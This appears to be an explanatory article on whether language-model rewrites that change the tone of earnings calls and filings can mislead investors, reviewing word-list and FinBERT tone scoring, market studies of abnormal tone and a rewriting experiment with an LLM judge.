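# AI-Generated Changes of Tone in Corporate Disclosures: Could They Mislead Investors, and How Are the Experiments Validated?

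## What tone is and when a change of tone misleads

Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange must report to investors regularly, and they do much of it in prose. A disclosure is any statement such a company makes to investors, from the annual report to managers' answers on a conference call. Its tone is how positive, confident or cautious it sounds, apart from the facts it states. Investors respond to tone as well as to figures. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write and rewrite prose on instruction. They have made tone easy to change, because one instruction can turn a cautious report into a confident one without changing any figures. Whether such a change can mislead depends on exactly what stayed the same and how the change affected readers' beliefs.

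### What companies disclose, and who reads it

Most listed companies in the United States file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. The annual report contains financial statements, which an independent accountant audits, and a section called Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), where management tells its story "in its own words", as *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), puts it. Companies also report quarterly earnings on Form 8-K, the current report that the companion guide *How to Read an 8-K* explains. A rule the SEC proposed in May, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies file twice a year instead of quarterly. It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's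 *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

Managers usually hold an earnings call around the time of the announcement. The call lasts thirty to sixty minutes, according to *Earnings Management and Tone Management*. Executives first deliver prepared remarks, which averaged about 3,000 words in the 35,203 calls that Matera (2025) collected in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*. Analysts and investors then ask questions and can challenge those remarks. Bochkay, Hales and Chava (2020) observe in *Hyperbole or Reality?* that managers have considerable latitude in the language they use on a call.

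Private investors, professional analysts and software all read the results, though private investors probably read less than the volume of filings suggests. Ravula (2021), in *Text Analysis in Financial Disclosures*, cites a count by the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, who found that the average company's annual report drew only 28.4 requests on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, immediately after filing. The count excludes copies read elsewhere. Analysts, many of whom work for banks and brokers, publish forecasts of earnings per share, and investors often treat the middle forecast, the consensus, as the market's expectation. Analysts issue most of their revisions just after an earnings call. Software downloads filings in bulk, scores their language and passes the scores to a trading model or a person.

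### One passage in three tones

Tone is easiest to see when the facts stand still. In this invented passage, a company reports a fall in revenue in three ways.

| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Cautious | Revenue fell 4% from a year ago, to a disappointing $480 million. Two large customers postponed orders. Those orders may arrive in the second half, but we remain wary. |
| Neutral | Revenue was $480 million, down 4% from a year ago. Two large customers postponed orders. Those orders may arrive in the second half. |
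| Confident | Revenue was a resilient $480 million, down only 4% from a year ago. Two large customers postponed orders. Those orders may arrive in the second half, and we are encouraged. |

The revenue, the percentage, the customers and the "may" are the same throughout, but the attitude that managers seem to take to them differs. Researchers often divide that attitude further. Matera treats sentiment (optimism), confidence and uncertainty as separate dimensions. Bochkay and colleagues separate the direction of the language from how extreme it is. For example, "good" and "spectacular" are both positive, but "spectacular" is more extreme.

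A company that has had a good year has reason to sound positive, so researchers try to isolate abnormal tone, the part that performance and circumstances do not explain. *Tone Management* (Huang, Teoh and Zhang, 2014) estimates it for earnings press releases with a statistical model that predicts tone from a company's performance, risk and complexity. Abnormal tone is the residual, the actual tone minus the predicted tone. If similar companies typically score −0.02 on some scale and this one scores +0.03, its abnormal tone is +0.05. Managers may know of a new contract that the accounts do not yet show, so the residual is not proof of spin.

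### How software scores tone

The simplest way to measure tone is with a word list. A program counts the positive words in a text, subtracts the number of negative ones and divides by the total number of words. If a toy list has "resilient" and "encouraged" as positive words and "disappointing" and "wary" as negative ones, the confident passage scores +2 in 30 words, or about +0.07, the cautious one scores −2 in 29 words, or about −0.07, and the neutral one scores zero. The list has to suit the field. According to Ravula, Loughran and McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the words the general-purpose Harvard Dictionary counts as negative in annual reports are not usually negative in finance. For example, "liability" is an ordinary balance-sheet term. Even a good list of positive and negative words will miss the effect of "only" in "down only 4%".

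Trained models learn from examples instead. *AI Trading* (2026) reports that FinBERT, a language model trained on a large body of financial text, is substantially more accurate than word lists on financial news and earnings communications. Such models turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The numbers for a word depend on the words around it, so a small qualifier can change them. Matera uses FinBERT to turn the prepared remarks of each call into 768 numbers, after masking every numeral so that the model uses only the words.

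A general-purpose language model can also score sentiment directly. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* (2026) instructs a model to rate an earnings call from −1 to +1, with slight hedging near −0.3 and a specific increase in guidance, the company's own forecast, near +1. This scale mixes tone with news, because hedging is a way of speaking and raising guidance is something the company has done. A higher score could come from a change in either, so an experiment on tone has to hold the news fixed.

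### Three standards for "only the tone changed"

The claim that a rewrite changes only tone can mean three things. A rewrite is figure-preserving if every number, unit, sign and date is unchanged. It is fact-preserving if it adds, drops or alters no factual claim, numerical or not. It is information-equivalent if it gives a reader the same reasons for belief as the original, including whatever the reader can fairly infer from the choice of words. This last idea comes from psychology, where Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two wordings information-equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to a decision from the speaker's choice between them.

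The standards come apart as soon as someone edits the neutral passage:

| Edit | Figures unchanged? | Facts unchanged? | Reasons for belief unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$480 million" to "$0.48 billion" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Revenue" to "Profit" | Yes | No | No |
| Postponed orders left out | Yes | No | No |
| "may arrive" to "will arrive" | Yes | Disputable | No |
| "down 4%" to "down only 4%" | Yes | Yes | No |

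A program that compares numbers would reject the harmless first edit and accept the other four, including a false statement about profit.

A rewrite can mislead by leaving claims out, so dropped claims need to be counted as well as false ones. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model compress MD&A sections and earnings calls to less than a twentieth of their length. Two other models then classified each text as supporting a bearish, neutral or bullish view. Compression changed the classification for 31.5% of MD&A sections and 24.9% of calls, compared with 7.0% and 5.7% when the models reread the original. The summaries were fluent and factually plausible, but in the MD&A sections the share of facts that supplied context, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% to 9%. When the researchers restored the missing context, 37% of the changed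 MD&A classifications returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added boilerplate or random facts. Summarising is a cruder operation than changing tone, but a rewrite that loses a single caveat has the same defect on a smaller scale.

The step from "may" to "will" is harder to classify. A manager who says the orders will arrive is wrong if they don't, while one who says they may arrive is not. The edit changes no digits, so it is figure-preserving. Even someone with access to the accounts couldn't refute either sentence on the day, since the second half has not happened yet. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, describe edits that turn possibility into certainty as adding no new verifiable fact while shifting what a paragraph commits its author to. The shift can be large. If the postponed orders are worth $30 million, and a reader gives them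 a 50% chance of arriving on the word "may" and a 90% chance on the word "will", expected revenue from them rises from $15 million to $27 million.

Whether the edit also preserves the facts depends on whether a commitment about the future counts as a factual claim. It is safer to count it as one, because otherwise an experimenter will attribute the effect of a changed forecast to tone. The looser rule allows many more edits. In an example from Jiang and colleagues of amplified sentiment that is meant to keep the facts intact, experts who think a policy may squeeze a company's margins and potentially lead to losses become experts who warn of a potential bankruptcy crisis. On a plain reading, bankruptcy is a new claim. The researchers acknowledge a "softer boundary" between acceptable amplification and semantic drift, or unintended change of meaning.

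"Down only 4%" contains nothing false and leaves nothing out, but it also conveys that managers consider the fall small. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan infers that she isn't going, though she never said so. Almost any change of tone that readers notice will also give them something to infer, and so will fail information equivalence. An experimenter can keep the figures the same and, with care, the facts, but cannot guarantee that a confident version gives readers no new reason for confidence.

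### Why a response to tone is not yet deception

Psychologists have usually treated a response to mere wording as a mistake by the listener. People rate beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", although the two are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects* that speakers do not choose such descriptions at random. Speakers are more likely to cite a research team's success rate if the team impresses them than if they think it is poor, even when the record is the same. A listener who thinks better of a team after hearing its success rate is therefore responding to real information.

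Managers' tone can be a similar clue, since managers see the order book before investors do. Ravula describes a study in which the accounting researcher Feng Li classified about 13 million forward-looking statements from MD&A sections. A more positive average tone was associated with higher future earnings, even after Li controlled for other predictors. An analyst would therefore have been right to raise a forecast because of a more positive tone.

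Investors also misjudge wording, sometimes reading too much into it and sometimes too little. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) covers 105,642 US calls. Among companies that beat expectations, the average share-price gain on announcement day, adjusted for other influences, was 4.38% for the calls with the least passive wording and 2.74% for those with the most. The gap closed over the following quarter, which suggests that investors had read too much into the passive wording. Among companies that missed expectations, passive wording made no difference to the share price on the day but predicted poor returns later, so investors seem to have overlooked a useful sign.

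A language model can break the link between tone and knowledge. Someone with no grounds for confidence can ask it to make a report sound confident. Readers who trust that tone may then be misled, even if they are reasonable, because trusting a confident tone serves them well with most speakers.

Readers can be misled without anyone having deceived them. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. An experiment on rewritten text can establish whether a change of tone leaves readers with less accurate beliefs. It cannot reveal a manager's intentions, and securities law has its own definition of a misleading statement.

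### A two-part test

For that purpose, a change of tone misleads if, on average, it moves readers' beliefs away from the outcome. The comparison should be with a neutral rewrite, which the same model produces without being asked to change the tone. Otherwise, the measured effect combines the effect of tone with the effect of rewording.

If analysts forecast earnings of $2.00 per share after reading the neutral rewrite and $2.10 after reading an optimistic one, the change of tone has changed their beliefs. If the company then earns $2.02, the optimistic tone has increased the forecast error from $0.02 to $0.08, but if it earns $2.12, the error has fallen from $0.12 to $0.02. The optimistic forecast is more accurate only if earnings exceed $2.05, the midpoint of the two forecasts. One company therefore can't show whether optimistic tone misleads analysts, because the same $0.10 increase can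 make a forecast more or less accurate depending on what the company earns.

Two companies can mislead the experimenter as well. Over this pair the average error falls, from $0.07 to $0.05, because the neutral forecasts happened to be seven cents too low on average. The general rule is simple if the optimistic version adds the same amount *d* to every forecast. Write *F* for the neutral forecast and *A* for actual earnings. The average squared error then changes by

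*d*² + 2*d* × (average of *F* − *A*).

A more optimistic tone makes forecasts worse unless they were already too low on average by more than *d*/2 (five cents here). Because the effect depends on this initial error, an experimenter needs to use many companies and report how far off readers' forecasts were without the change of tone.

Ten cents of earnings matters more for a $5 share than for a $400 one, so researchers often divide earnings by the share price and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At a share price of $40, a forecast of $2.00 is 5.00% of the price and a forecast of $2.10 is 5.25%, a difference of 25 basis points. Matera uses this scale for both analysts' forecasts and actual earnings, and compares how strongly a given kind of wording is tied to each. Analysts overreact to the wording if it shifts predicted forecasts more than predicted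 earnings, and leave information unused if it shifts forecasts less.

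## How investors and analysts respond to tone

Researchers broadly agree that share prices usually rise a little when a disclosure written by people sounds more positive. They disagree about what happens over the following months. Some studies find that prices keep rising, which suggests that the tone carried real information that investors were slow to use. Others find that prices fall back, which suggests that the tone misled investors. Neither pattern is proof, because managers choose their words in response to news, and the news also affects the price.

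### How large the first response is

In a typical market study, a program scores the tone of thousands of disclosures, and the researcher tests whether companies with higher scores had higher abnormal returns over the next few days. An abnormal return is the part of a share's gain or loss that the wider market's movements do not explain. Because tone scales differ, researchers often report the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in tone. A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one disclosure's tone and the average.

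Henry (2008) studied earnings press releases with a word list designed for them and found that tone helped predict the market's short-term reaction. Henry's score, which Tabatabaei (2025) also uses in *Mixed Messages*, is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the sum of the two. A 1,000-word release with 30 positive words and 20 negative ones scores +0.20, but dividing by all the words would give only +0.01. If a model adds neutral words when it rewrites the release, this second score falls but Henry's stays the same.

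According to *A Game of Disclosing "Other Events"* (Cao, Qin and Shu, 2024), Loughran and McDonald (2011) found that an annual report one standard deviation more positive in tone was associated with a 0.11% higher return, or about four cents on a $40 share. They measured tone with a word list they made for financial text. A general list makes errors that do not average out. The Harvard dictionary, for example, counts "tax" and "foreign" as negative, as Huang and colleagues point out. A profitable exporter mentions tax and foreign sales often, so its reports would score as negative every year, and a study could mistake its line of business for its managers' attitude.

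A financial word list can also measure tone poorly when a researcher applies it to a kind of document it wasn't built for. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2019), in *Automatic summarization of earnings releases*, asked people to judge how biased summaries of earnings releases were. The participants' judgments matched tone scores from Henry's list but not scores from Loughran and McDonald's, which was built from annual reports.

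Price and co-authors (2012) extended the method to earnings calls and found that tone predicted both abnormal returns and trading volume. The effect of tone is harder to isolate in calls because managers often speak a few hours after the press release and also answer analysts' questions. Researchers who don't account for the release and the questions will attribute the effects of both to the managers' tone.

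Because some companies always sound cheerful, *Management's tone change, post earnings announcement drift and accruals* compares the tone of each company's MD&A section with that of its own earlier filings. Stock prices around the filing date moved with the change in tone, even after the researchers controlled for the earnings surprise and for accruals, the part of earnings not yet received as cash.

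Effects of this size are hard to detect. In Huang and colleagues' sample of annual earnings announcements, share returns over three days had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher comparing two groups of companies would need about 14,000 announcements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points in average returns. One company's share price after one upbeat report is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of the report's wording.

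### Abnormal tone and what follows it

Huang and colleagues estimated abnormal tone for 14,475 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. For each year they fitted an equation of this form:

tone = *a* + *b*₁ × earnings + *b*₂ × share return + … + *b*₁₃ × forecast earnings + residual

The thirteen measures include profits and losses, the gap between earnings and analysts' forecasts, the company's size and age, the volatility of its shares, and the number of businesses it runs. The residual, or abnormal tone, had a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points, equivalent to about seven extra positive words per thousand, net of negative ones.

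The researchers ranked the releases by abnormal tone and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth, other things equal. Shares in the top tenth gained 0.59% more over the three days around the announcement, but then returned 2.12% less over the next 60 trading days and 3.84% less over the next 120. When abnormal tone was one standard deviation higher, earnings were lower by 0.20% of total assets in the following year and by 0.41% in the third year. The third-year difference is about 11% of the median company's earnings, although the statistical evidence is weaker for the second and third years than for the first.

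Abnormal tone was also higher when managers had more reason to impress. An increase of one standard deviation in abnormal tone was associated with 7.3% higher odds of just meeting or beating analysts' forecasts and 11.3% higher odds that the company would restate its earnings because of irregularities within two years. Abnormal tone was lower before chief executives received large grants of share options. A low share price helps the executive then, because it usually sets the price at which the executive can later buy shares. Huang and colleagues conclude that managers use tone strategically to mislead investors.

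The evidence for that conclusion has several weaknesses. The thirteen measures together explain only 4.41% of the variation in tone, so the residual contains nearly all of it. The residual includes any spin or private knowledge, but also the writing habits of whoever drafts the release and errors from the word list.

In the equation, tone also rises or falls with performance in a straight line. D'Augusta and DeAngelis (2020), in *Tone Concavity around Expected Earnings*, found that tone becomes more positive as earnings climb towards expectations, and less positive as they climb further above. A straight line fitted to this hump-shaped relationship runs too low near the peak, so companies that just meet expectations would tend to have positive residuals even if their tone were ordinary for companies in their position. This could account for some of the link between abnormal tone and just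 meeting forecasts.

The results also depend on the word list. With Henry's list, Huang and colleagues still found an initial price gain, of 0.45%, but abnormal tone no longer reliably predicted lower earnings. With an adapted Harvard list, abnormal tone predicted lower earnings but had no reliable relation to share prices. Loughran and McDonald's list best supports both parts of the argument, that investors respond to abnormal tone and that they are wrong to do so.

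### Why market studies cannot separate tone from news

Suppose half the companies in a group each announce a large new contract in their press releases, and the news raises their share prices by 2%. Their managers are pleased and use ten net positive words per thousand, while managers at the other companies use four. Even if wording itself has no effect on prices, a researcher who compares tone with returns will find that six extra positive words per thousand go with a 2% gain, or about 0.33% per word. Controlling for earnings does not remove this correlation, because the contracts are not yet in the accounts.

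The general form of the problem is a standard result in statistics. Let *T* be tone, *N* the news that the researcher has not measured, β the true effect of tone on the share price and γ the effect of the news. A regression of returns on tone alone does not estimate β. It estimates

β + γ × Cov(*T*, *N*) / Var(*T*),

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far tone and news move together, and the variance, Var, how much tone varies. In the example, β is zero and the second term is 0.33%. The error can also go the other way. If managers write most cheerfully when they have bad news to cover, the covariance is negative, and the regression will understate the effect of tone. Calculating abnormal tone removes only the news that the thirteen measures capture.

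A later fall in price does not prove that a release's tone misled investors. Managers may write a cheerful release when they know that a large customer is about to leave, but the share price would fall when the customer left, whatever the tone. In Huang and colleagues' results, the fall over 60 trading days is more than three times the initial gain, so it must be more than a reversal of that gain. Some of the fall probably reflects bad news that was coming anyway. The initial gain of 0.59% is a better guide to the effect the wording might have had, though it may also include the effect of unmeasured news.

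### The search for a neutral benchmark

Researchers cannot see what a company would have written without an incentive to impress, so they look for a substitute. Cao and colleagues compare different kinds of filing. A company that files a Form 8-K normally reports under a heading that the SEC defines in detail, such as a change of auditor. The form also has a voluntary item called "Other Events", for anything else that the company thinks shareholders should know. This item takes up only 64 words of the SEC's 24 pages of guidance. Cao and colleagues scored the tone of 489,817 filings from 2004 to 2020 with Loughran and McDonald's word list. The table shows the change in abnormal return associated with tone that was one standard deviation more positive.

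| Type of 8-K filing | First four days | Next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Includes "Other Events" | +0.19% | −0.21% |
| "Other Events" only | +0.25% | −0.33% |
| No "Other Events" | +0.06% | +0.11% |

The gain disappears only where companies have the most freedom over what they write. Positive tone under "Other Events" was followed by lower profitability over the next two years, while positive tone in the remaining filings was followed by higher profitability. The reversal was strongest for subjects that are hard to check, such as drug research and legal disputes. This is better evidence of misleading tone than an average over all filings, but the filings differ in subject as well as in how much freedom companies have, and some subjects, such as drug trials, have uncertain outcomes whatever tone a company uses.

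The contrast between filings may help explain why earlier studies of press releases disagree. In *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, Demers and Vega examined over 20,000 earnings announcements from 1998 to 2006. Unexpected optimism raised prices at first, and they then kept drifting upwards, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues point out that they kept companies with merger or dividend news in order to study managers' incentives, whereas Demers and Vega dropped announcements made within two weeks of such news. They also argue that overall tone and changes in it contain more information about the business than abnormal tone does. On this reading, prices keep rising when positive tone reflects knowledge of the business, and fall back when it reflects a wish to impress. A tone that a language model adds on request reflects no such knowledge, so studies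 of unsupported optimism are the closer comparison for AI rewriting.

A press release's title can also be compared with one that an AI system writes for the same text. According to a press release from BlueSky Education, Doron Israeli of Nazarbayev University and co-authors analysed more than 18,000 releases in which over 3,600 companies gave guidance about future results. The companies' titles were more positive than the text beneath them, while the AI-written titles and independent media coverage were not. Share prices rose more than expected when the title was more positive, even if the disclosure was neutral or negative. The AI-written titles are a useful comparison because they are based on the same facts as the companies' own. They don't show what share prices would have been under those titles, since no investor traded on them.

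A headline can also mislead through the facts it selects, even when they are all accurate. A related study counted the figures in the headlines of earnings press releases. Headlines with more figures were associated with a stronger initial reaction and then, according to the American Accounting Association's summary, a reversal larger than the initial boost. Experimenters who want to study tone alone therefore have to keep the facts, their order and their prominence the same.

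Tabatabaei looks for conflicts in tone between a company's press release and its earnings call, using 29,583 pairs from S&P 500 companies between 2006 and 2023. A document counts as positive if it has more positive than negative words. About 90% of calls were positive, but only 36% of press releases were. When the two conflicted, the share price at first fell less than when both were negative, and then drifted down. The drift was steepest after a positive release and a negative call, with returns over the following two months 1.55 percentage points lower than when both were negative. Company insiders also sold more shares in the week after a conflict.

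Tabatabaei attributes the pattern to managers who deliberately send mixed messages to make bad news harder to interpret. But the conflicts involve the choice of facts as well as tone. In Tabatabaei's example, Amazon's release for the second quarter of 2013 listed successes such as the Kindle Fire HD tablet and a partnership with Viacom. The prepared remarks on the call gave the same figures but left out those successes.

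To check that the conflicts were not random, Tabatabaei ran a placebo test with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model was told to turn the prepared remarks from calls in 2022 into press releases, using only the remarks and keeping their tone. Its releases conflicted with the calls in 8.9% of cases, compared with 68.3% for the companies' real releases. This gap rules out very little, because the model worked from the call itself and its release was almost bound to match. A company writes its release as a separate document and usually adds a legal caution with words such as "adversely" and "failure", which the word list counts as negative. A fairer placebo would be a release that a neutral writer prepared from the same accounts and news without seeing the call.

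Even when told to preserve the tone, the model produced a text whose tone score had the opposite sign in about one of every eleven attempts. The measure is crude, and a word or two can change the sign of a score close to zero, but experimenters should not assume that a rewrite meant to be neutral leaves the tone unchanged.

### What laboratory studies add

An experimenter can separate the effect of tone from the effect of news by writing two versions of a disclosure about the same company and randomly assigning each reader to one of them. Both groups then receive the same underlying news. If their average judgments differ by more than chance would allow, a difference between the versions caused the gap, though the versions may differ in more than tone.

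In *When the Use of Positive Language Backfires*, Tan, Wang and Zhou (2014) varied the tone and readability of an earnings release. When the text was easy to read, tone did not affect readers' judgments of future earnings. When it was hard to read, positive language raised the judgments of less sophisticated readers and lowered those of more sophisticated ones. An average over both groups could therefore have shown no effect even if tone influenced both. An AI model that rewrites a disclosure to change its tone may also make it easier to read, and so weaken the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

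Cardinaels and colleagues gave people an earnings release with either the managers' own summary or one produced by LexRank, an algorithm that picks out the sentences most similar to the rest of the text. Readers with the LexRank summary valued the company lower and were more confident in their valuations. The participants had taken an average of 3.8 accounting or finance courses, close to the figure for private investors in earlier research.

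The summaries differed in content as well as tone. A separate test used summaries of an earnings release from the retailer Target, which had suffered a credit-card breach and was struggling in Canada. About 35% of readers noted that the managers' summary lacked important information about those problems, compared with 19% for the automatic summary. In the main experiment, the automatic summary was also slightly easier to read. The lower valuations are good evidence that managers' summaries flatter their companies, but they do not show how much of the flattery comes from tone.

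US companies must report to investors any material weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in the accounts. Joseph Brazel, Matthew Starliper and Yao Yu read 200 of these reports and found that managers most often wrote defensively, stressing that no system of controls can be perfect, and used "we" and "our". The researchers then ran an experiment with 96 MBA students, which North Carolina State University announced in 2024. The students were more willing to invest when the report was less defensive and referred to "management" instead. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that the wording companies prefer is also the most persuasive.

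According to the American Accounting Association's *Management's Communication Style When Disclosing Material Weaknesses in Internal Control*, a summary of the paper, the wording affected how much effort readers thought managers were making and how adequate they found the explanation. Those impressions then influenced the decision to invest. But according to Brazel, management said in the more successful reports that it was developing safeguards, which gives readers a good reason to think better of the managers. The reports therefore differed in their factual claims as well as their wording, so part of the effect may be due to the safeguards.

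Laboratory settings are also much simpler than a market. Participants read one short document about one company because the experimenter asks them to, while an investor may have already read the news or may never open the report. Participants usually risk none of their own money. In a market, other investors can trade against someone who overreacts, and a few well-funded ones may correct the price. A laboratory study can therefore show that tone changes a reader's judgment, but not that it changes a share price.

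### Which readers respond most

Cao and colleagues find that private investors are the most exposed to being misled by tone. They treat manual downloads from EDGAR as a sign of private interest and automated downloads as a sign of institutional interest. When private interest was one standard deviation higher, the initial response to the tone of "Other Events" disclosures was 1.5 times stronger and the reversal was 15% weaker. Institutional interest showed no such pattern. Private investors also tended to buy after positive filings and continued to do so after the first four days, which may have delayed the correction. Downloads are an imperfect measure because professionals also download filings manually, but the researchers also found larger mispricing in companies with fewer institutional shareholders. This is consistent with the experiment by Tan, Wang and Zhou, in which positive language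 led only less sophisticated readers to make more favorable judgments.

Conflicting messages affect professional readers too. The S&P 500 companies in Tabatabaei's sample are among those that analysts follow most closely, yet their share prices took about two months to reflect conflicting messages. Analysts' forecasts became less precise after a conflict. Trading volume fell and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which suggests that investors were unsure and waited. If they had confidently reached different conclusions, trading should have increased.

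*Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers* compares managers who speak plainly on earnings calls with those who habitually use words such as "approximately", "probably" and "maybe". Analysts and the stock market respond less, and more slowly, to earnings news from vague managers. A cautious version of a disclosure might therefore weaken the response to both good and bad news, and an experiment could easily miss this. Suppose that plain wording leads analysts to raise their forecasts by 20 cents after good news and cut them by 20 cents after bad news, while cautious wording reduces both changes to 10 cents. With equal numbers of good-news and bad-news companies, the average forecast is the same under both wordings, although caution has changed every forecast by 10 cents. The experimenter would have to analyse the two groups separately to see the effect.

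Whether a smaller response is a mistake depends on how much the analyst should have responded. To judge this, Zhenzhen Fan and Fred Liu (2025) measure the fraction of an analyst's earlier forecast error that the revision after the call corrects, as LeCompte describes in *Analyst Misinterpretation of Tones of Earnings Calls*. If an analyst forecasts $2.00 before the call and the company later earns $2.20, the error is 20 cents. A revision to $2.15 corrects 75% of it, which is an underreaction, and a revision to $2.30 corrects 150%, which is an overreaction. If a more confident version of the same call moved the analyst from $2.15 to $2.30, the remaining error would double from five cents to ten.

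## An experiment with rewritten earnings calls, from data to results

Giuseppe Matera, a doctoral student at the Swiss Finance Institute and EPFL in Lausanne, set out to compare different wordings of thousands of earnings calls, whereas a laboratory experiment usually tests wording on one company's disclosure at a time. He trained a statistical model to predict analysts' forecasts from real calls, had a language model rewrite the calls, and measured how much the predictions changed.

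Matera writes that in the ideal experiment, a group of analysts would reset their beliefs, hear the same call in different words and forecast again. The study simulates this because it is infeasible with real analysts, and the abstract of a May 2026 talk calls such variation "impossible to obtain experimentally". It is impossible if the same analysts must forget the first version before they forecast again, but a laboratory study could randomly assign different versions to different analysts. The real advantage of a simulation is scale, because a trained model can process every version of thousands of calls, while few professionals would agree to read that many.

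### The calls, the forecasts and the model

The study covers 35,203 calls in which US companies presented their annual results. Matera used only the prepared remarks, the most structured part of a call, and matched each call with the forecasts that analysts issued in the following 15 days. This short window excludes most later news. The median of these forecasts is the consensus. For earnings one year ahead, the sample has 34,798 observations on 5,338 companies, with forecasts from 8,242 analysts.

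The model predicts two main outcomes:

expected change = *F* − *E*₀

realised change = *E*₁ − *E*₀

Here *E*₀ is the earnings the company has just reported, *F* is the new consensus forecast for a later year, and *E*₁ is what the company actually earns in that year. All three are fractions of the share price at the time of the call. Subtracting the realised change from the expected change gives *F* − *E*₁, the analysts' forecast error. A third outcome, disagreement, is the standard deviation of the individual forecasts.

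An expected change in earnings differs from a forecast revision. Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn $1.90 this year and $2.10 next year, a rise of 20 cents. The company reports $2.00, and the analyst raises next year's forecast to $2.15. The revision is 5 cents upward, but the expected change has fallen to 15 cents. The 2025 paper analyses expected changes, whereas the May 2026 abstract refers to "predicted analyst revisions". Anyone comparing the two should check which outcome a result describes.

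Matera dropped the highest and lowest 5% of values for each outcome, which left 31,318 expected changes at the one-year horizon. This keeps extreme values from distorting the model, but it also removes the companies analysts were most optimistic or pessimistic about.

The model receives the prepared remarks as FinBERT embeddings of 768 numbers each, with every numeral in the text masked. This masks dates too, so the model cannot get clues about the future from them. The study's version of FinBERT was trained on text from no later than 2017, so the embeddings are less likely to reflect events after the calls.

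Another 446 inputs are figures about the company, including its three main financial statements, 153 characteristics of its shares and business, the latest earnings surprise, and the abnormal return on its shares at the date of the call. The model uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups by simple conditions, such as whether profit rose, and corrects some of the earlier trees' error.

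Matera trained the model on the earliest 70% of observations and tested it on the latest 30%, about 9,400 observations at the one-year horizon. Splitting by date imitates real forecasting, which can use only past data. The treatment effects come from rewritten versions of calls in the test set, so the model had not seen the originals in training.

### How much the words add to the figures

A rewritten call can change the model's prediction only if the model uses the words. On their own, the embeddings explain roughly 25–40% of the variation in expected changes and in disagreement. The company's accounts explain much of the same variation, because even without numerals the remarks reveal the company's industry and whether it had a good year. Matera therefore compared a model that uses only the figures with one that also uses the words. The table shows R-squared, the share of variation in the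 test data that each model explains, for outcomes one year ahead.

| Outcome | Figures only | Figures and words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change | 68.45% | 69.35% |
| Disagreement | 57.91% | 58.55% |
| Realised change | 54.59% | 55.81% |

Adding the words improves the predictions only slightly. For expected changes, the unexplained share falls from 31.55% to 30.65%, so the average squared error falls by just under 3%. Matera reports a reduction of 9.70%, but this overstates the improvement because it includes a correction, devised by the econometricians Todd Clark and Kenneth West, for the extra noise that a model with 768 more inputs picks up. The correction is a sound way to test whether the words contain any additional information, and they clearly do. The test statistic is 11.67, and a value of about 2 would usually be convincing.

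The model's average squared error was 8.38% lower than the analysts' at one year, 27.50% lower at two years and 31.64% lower at three. With the figures alone, the error was still 26.42% lower at two years and 29.59% lower at three, so the words added about one percentage point at two years and two points at three. Larry Swedroe's summary for investors, *Corporate Narratives Shape Analyst Expectations*, nevertheless credits the words with the large gains at longer horizons, and Matera's discussion does much the same.

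### Six ways to rewrite a call

Matera produced the versions with Llama 3 70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It rewrote the remarks paragraph by paragraph, in order, within a narrow range of word counts. A similar length matters because a longer version could add claims and a shorter one could lose them. Matera chose common settings that allow some randomness in word choice, so the same instruction can produce a different version each time.

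| Direction | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Decisive language, without hedging |
| Sentiment | More optimism, with successes highlighted |
| Uncertainty | More emphasis on risks, in cautious language |
| Guidance | Clearer statements of expectations and plans |
| Jargon | More technical and financial terms |
| Global focus | Links between the results and the wider economy |

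These are plausible things to vary. In a separate test on the original calls, Matera had Llama 3.1 rate every part of each call from 1 to 10 in each direction. The six average ratings explained about 25–35% as much as the full embeddings did, which is a large share given that each embedding has 768 numbers.

However, only some of the directions concern tone. A company that gives clearer guidance tells investors something new, and one that links its results to inflation explains them differently. The instruction on uncertainty may also lead to new content, since the easiest way to emphasise risks is to name some. Matera says the instructions told Llama to preserve the figures. But as worded in the appendix, only the jargon instruction also requires the meaning and facts to stay the same, and some of the published before-and-after excerpts change more than tone. Confidence and sentiment are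 the most relevant directions for testing whether tone alone can mislead, and uncertainty is relevant if the rewrite adds no new risks.

Hindsight could still enter through the rewriting step, despite FinBERT's age. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, after nearly all the calls had taken place, so the model's training data may have included news of how the companies later fared. If so, when asked to highlight a company's successes, Llama 3 could mention products that only later proved successful. Matera argues that hindsight cannot affect the results because the predictive model was trained before the rewriting began. This rules out hindsight in the predictive model, but the rewritten text it receives could still contain some.

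### The LLM judge

Language models make mistakes when they rewrite, and checking every version by hand would be slow and subjective, so Matera used a second instance of Llama 3 70B as an LLM judge. He gave it an original excerpt and the rewritten version, without worked examples, and asked whether the new text kept the same numbers and structure while clearly changing the tone. The possible answers were "Yes", "Not sure" and "No".

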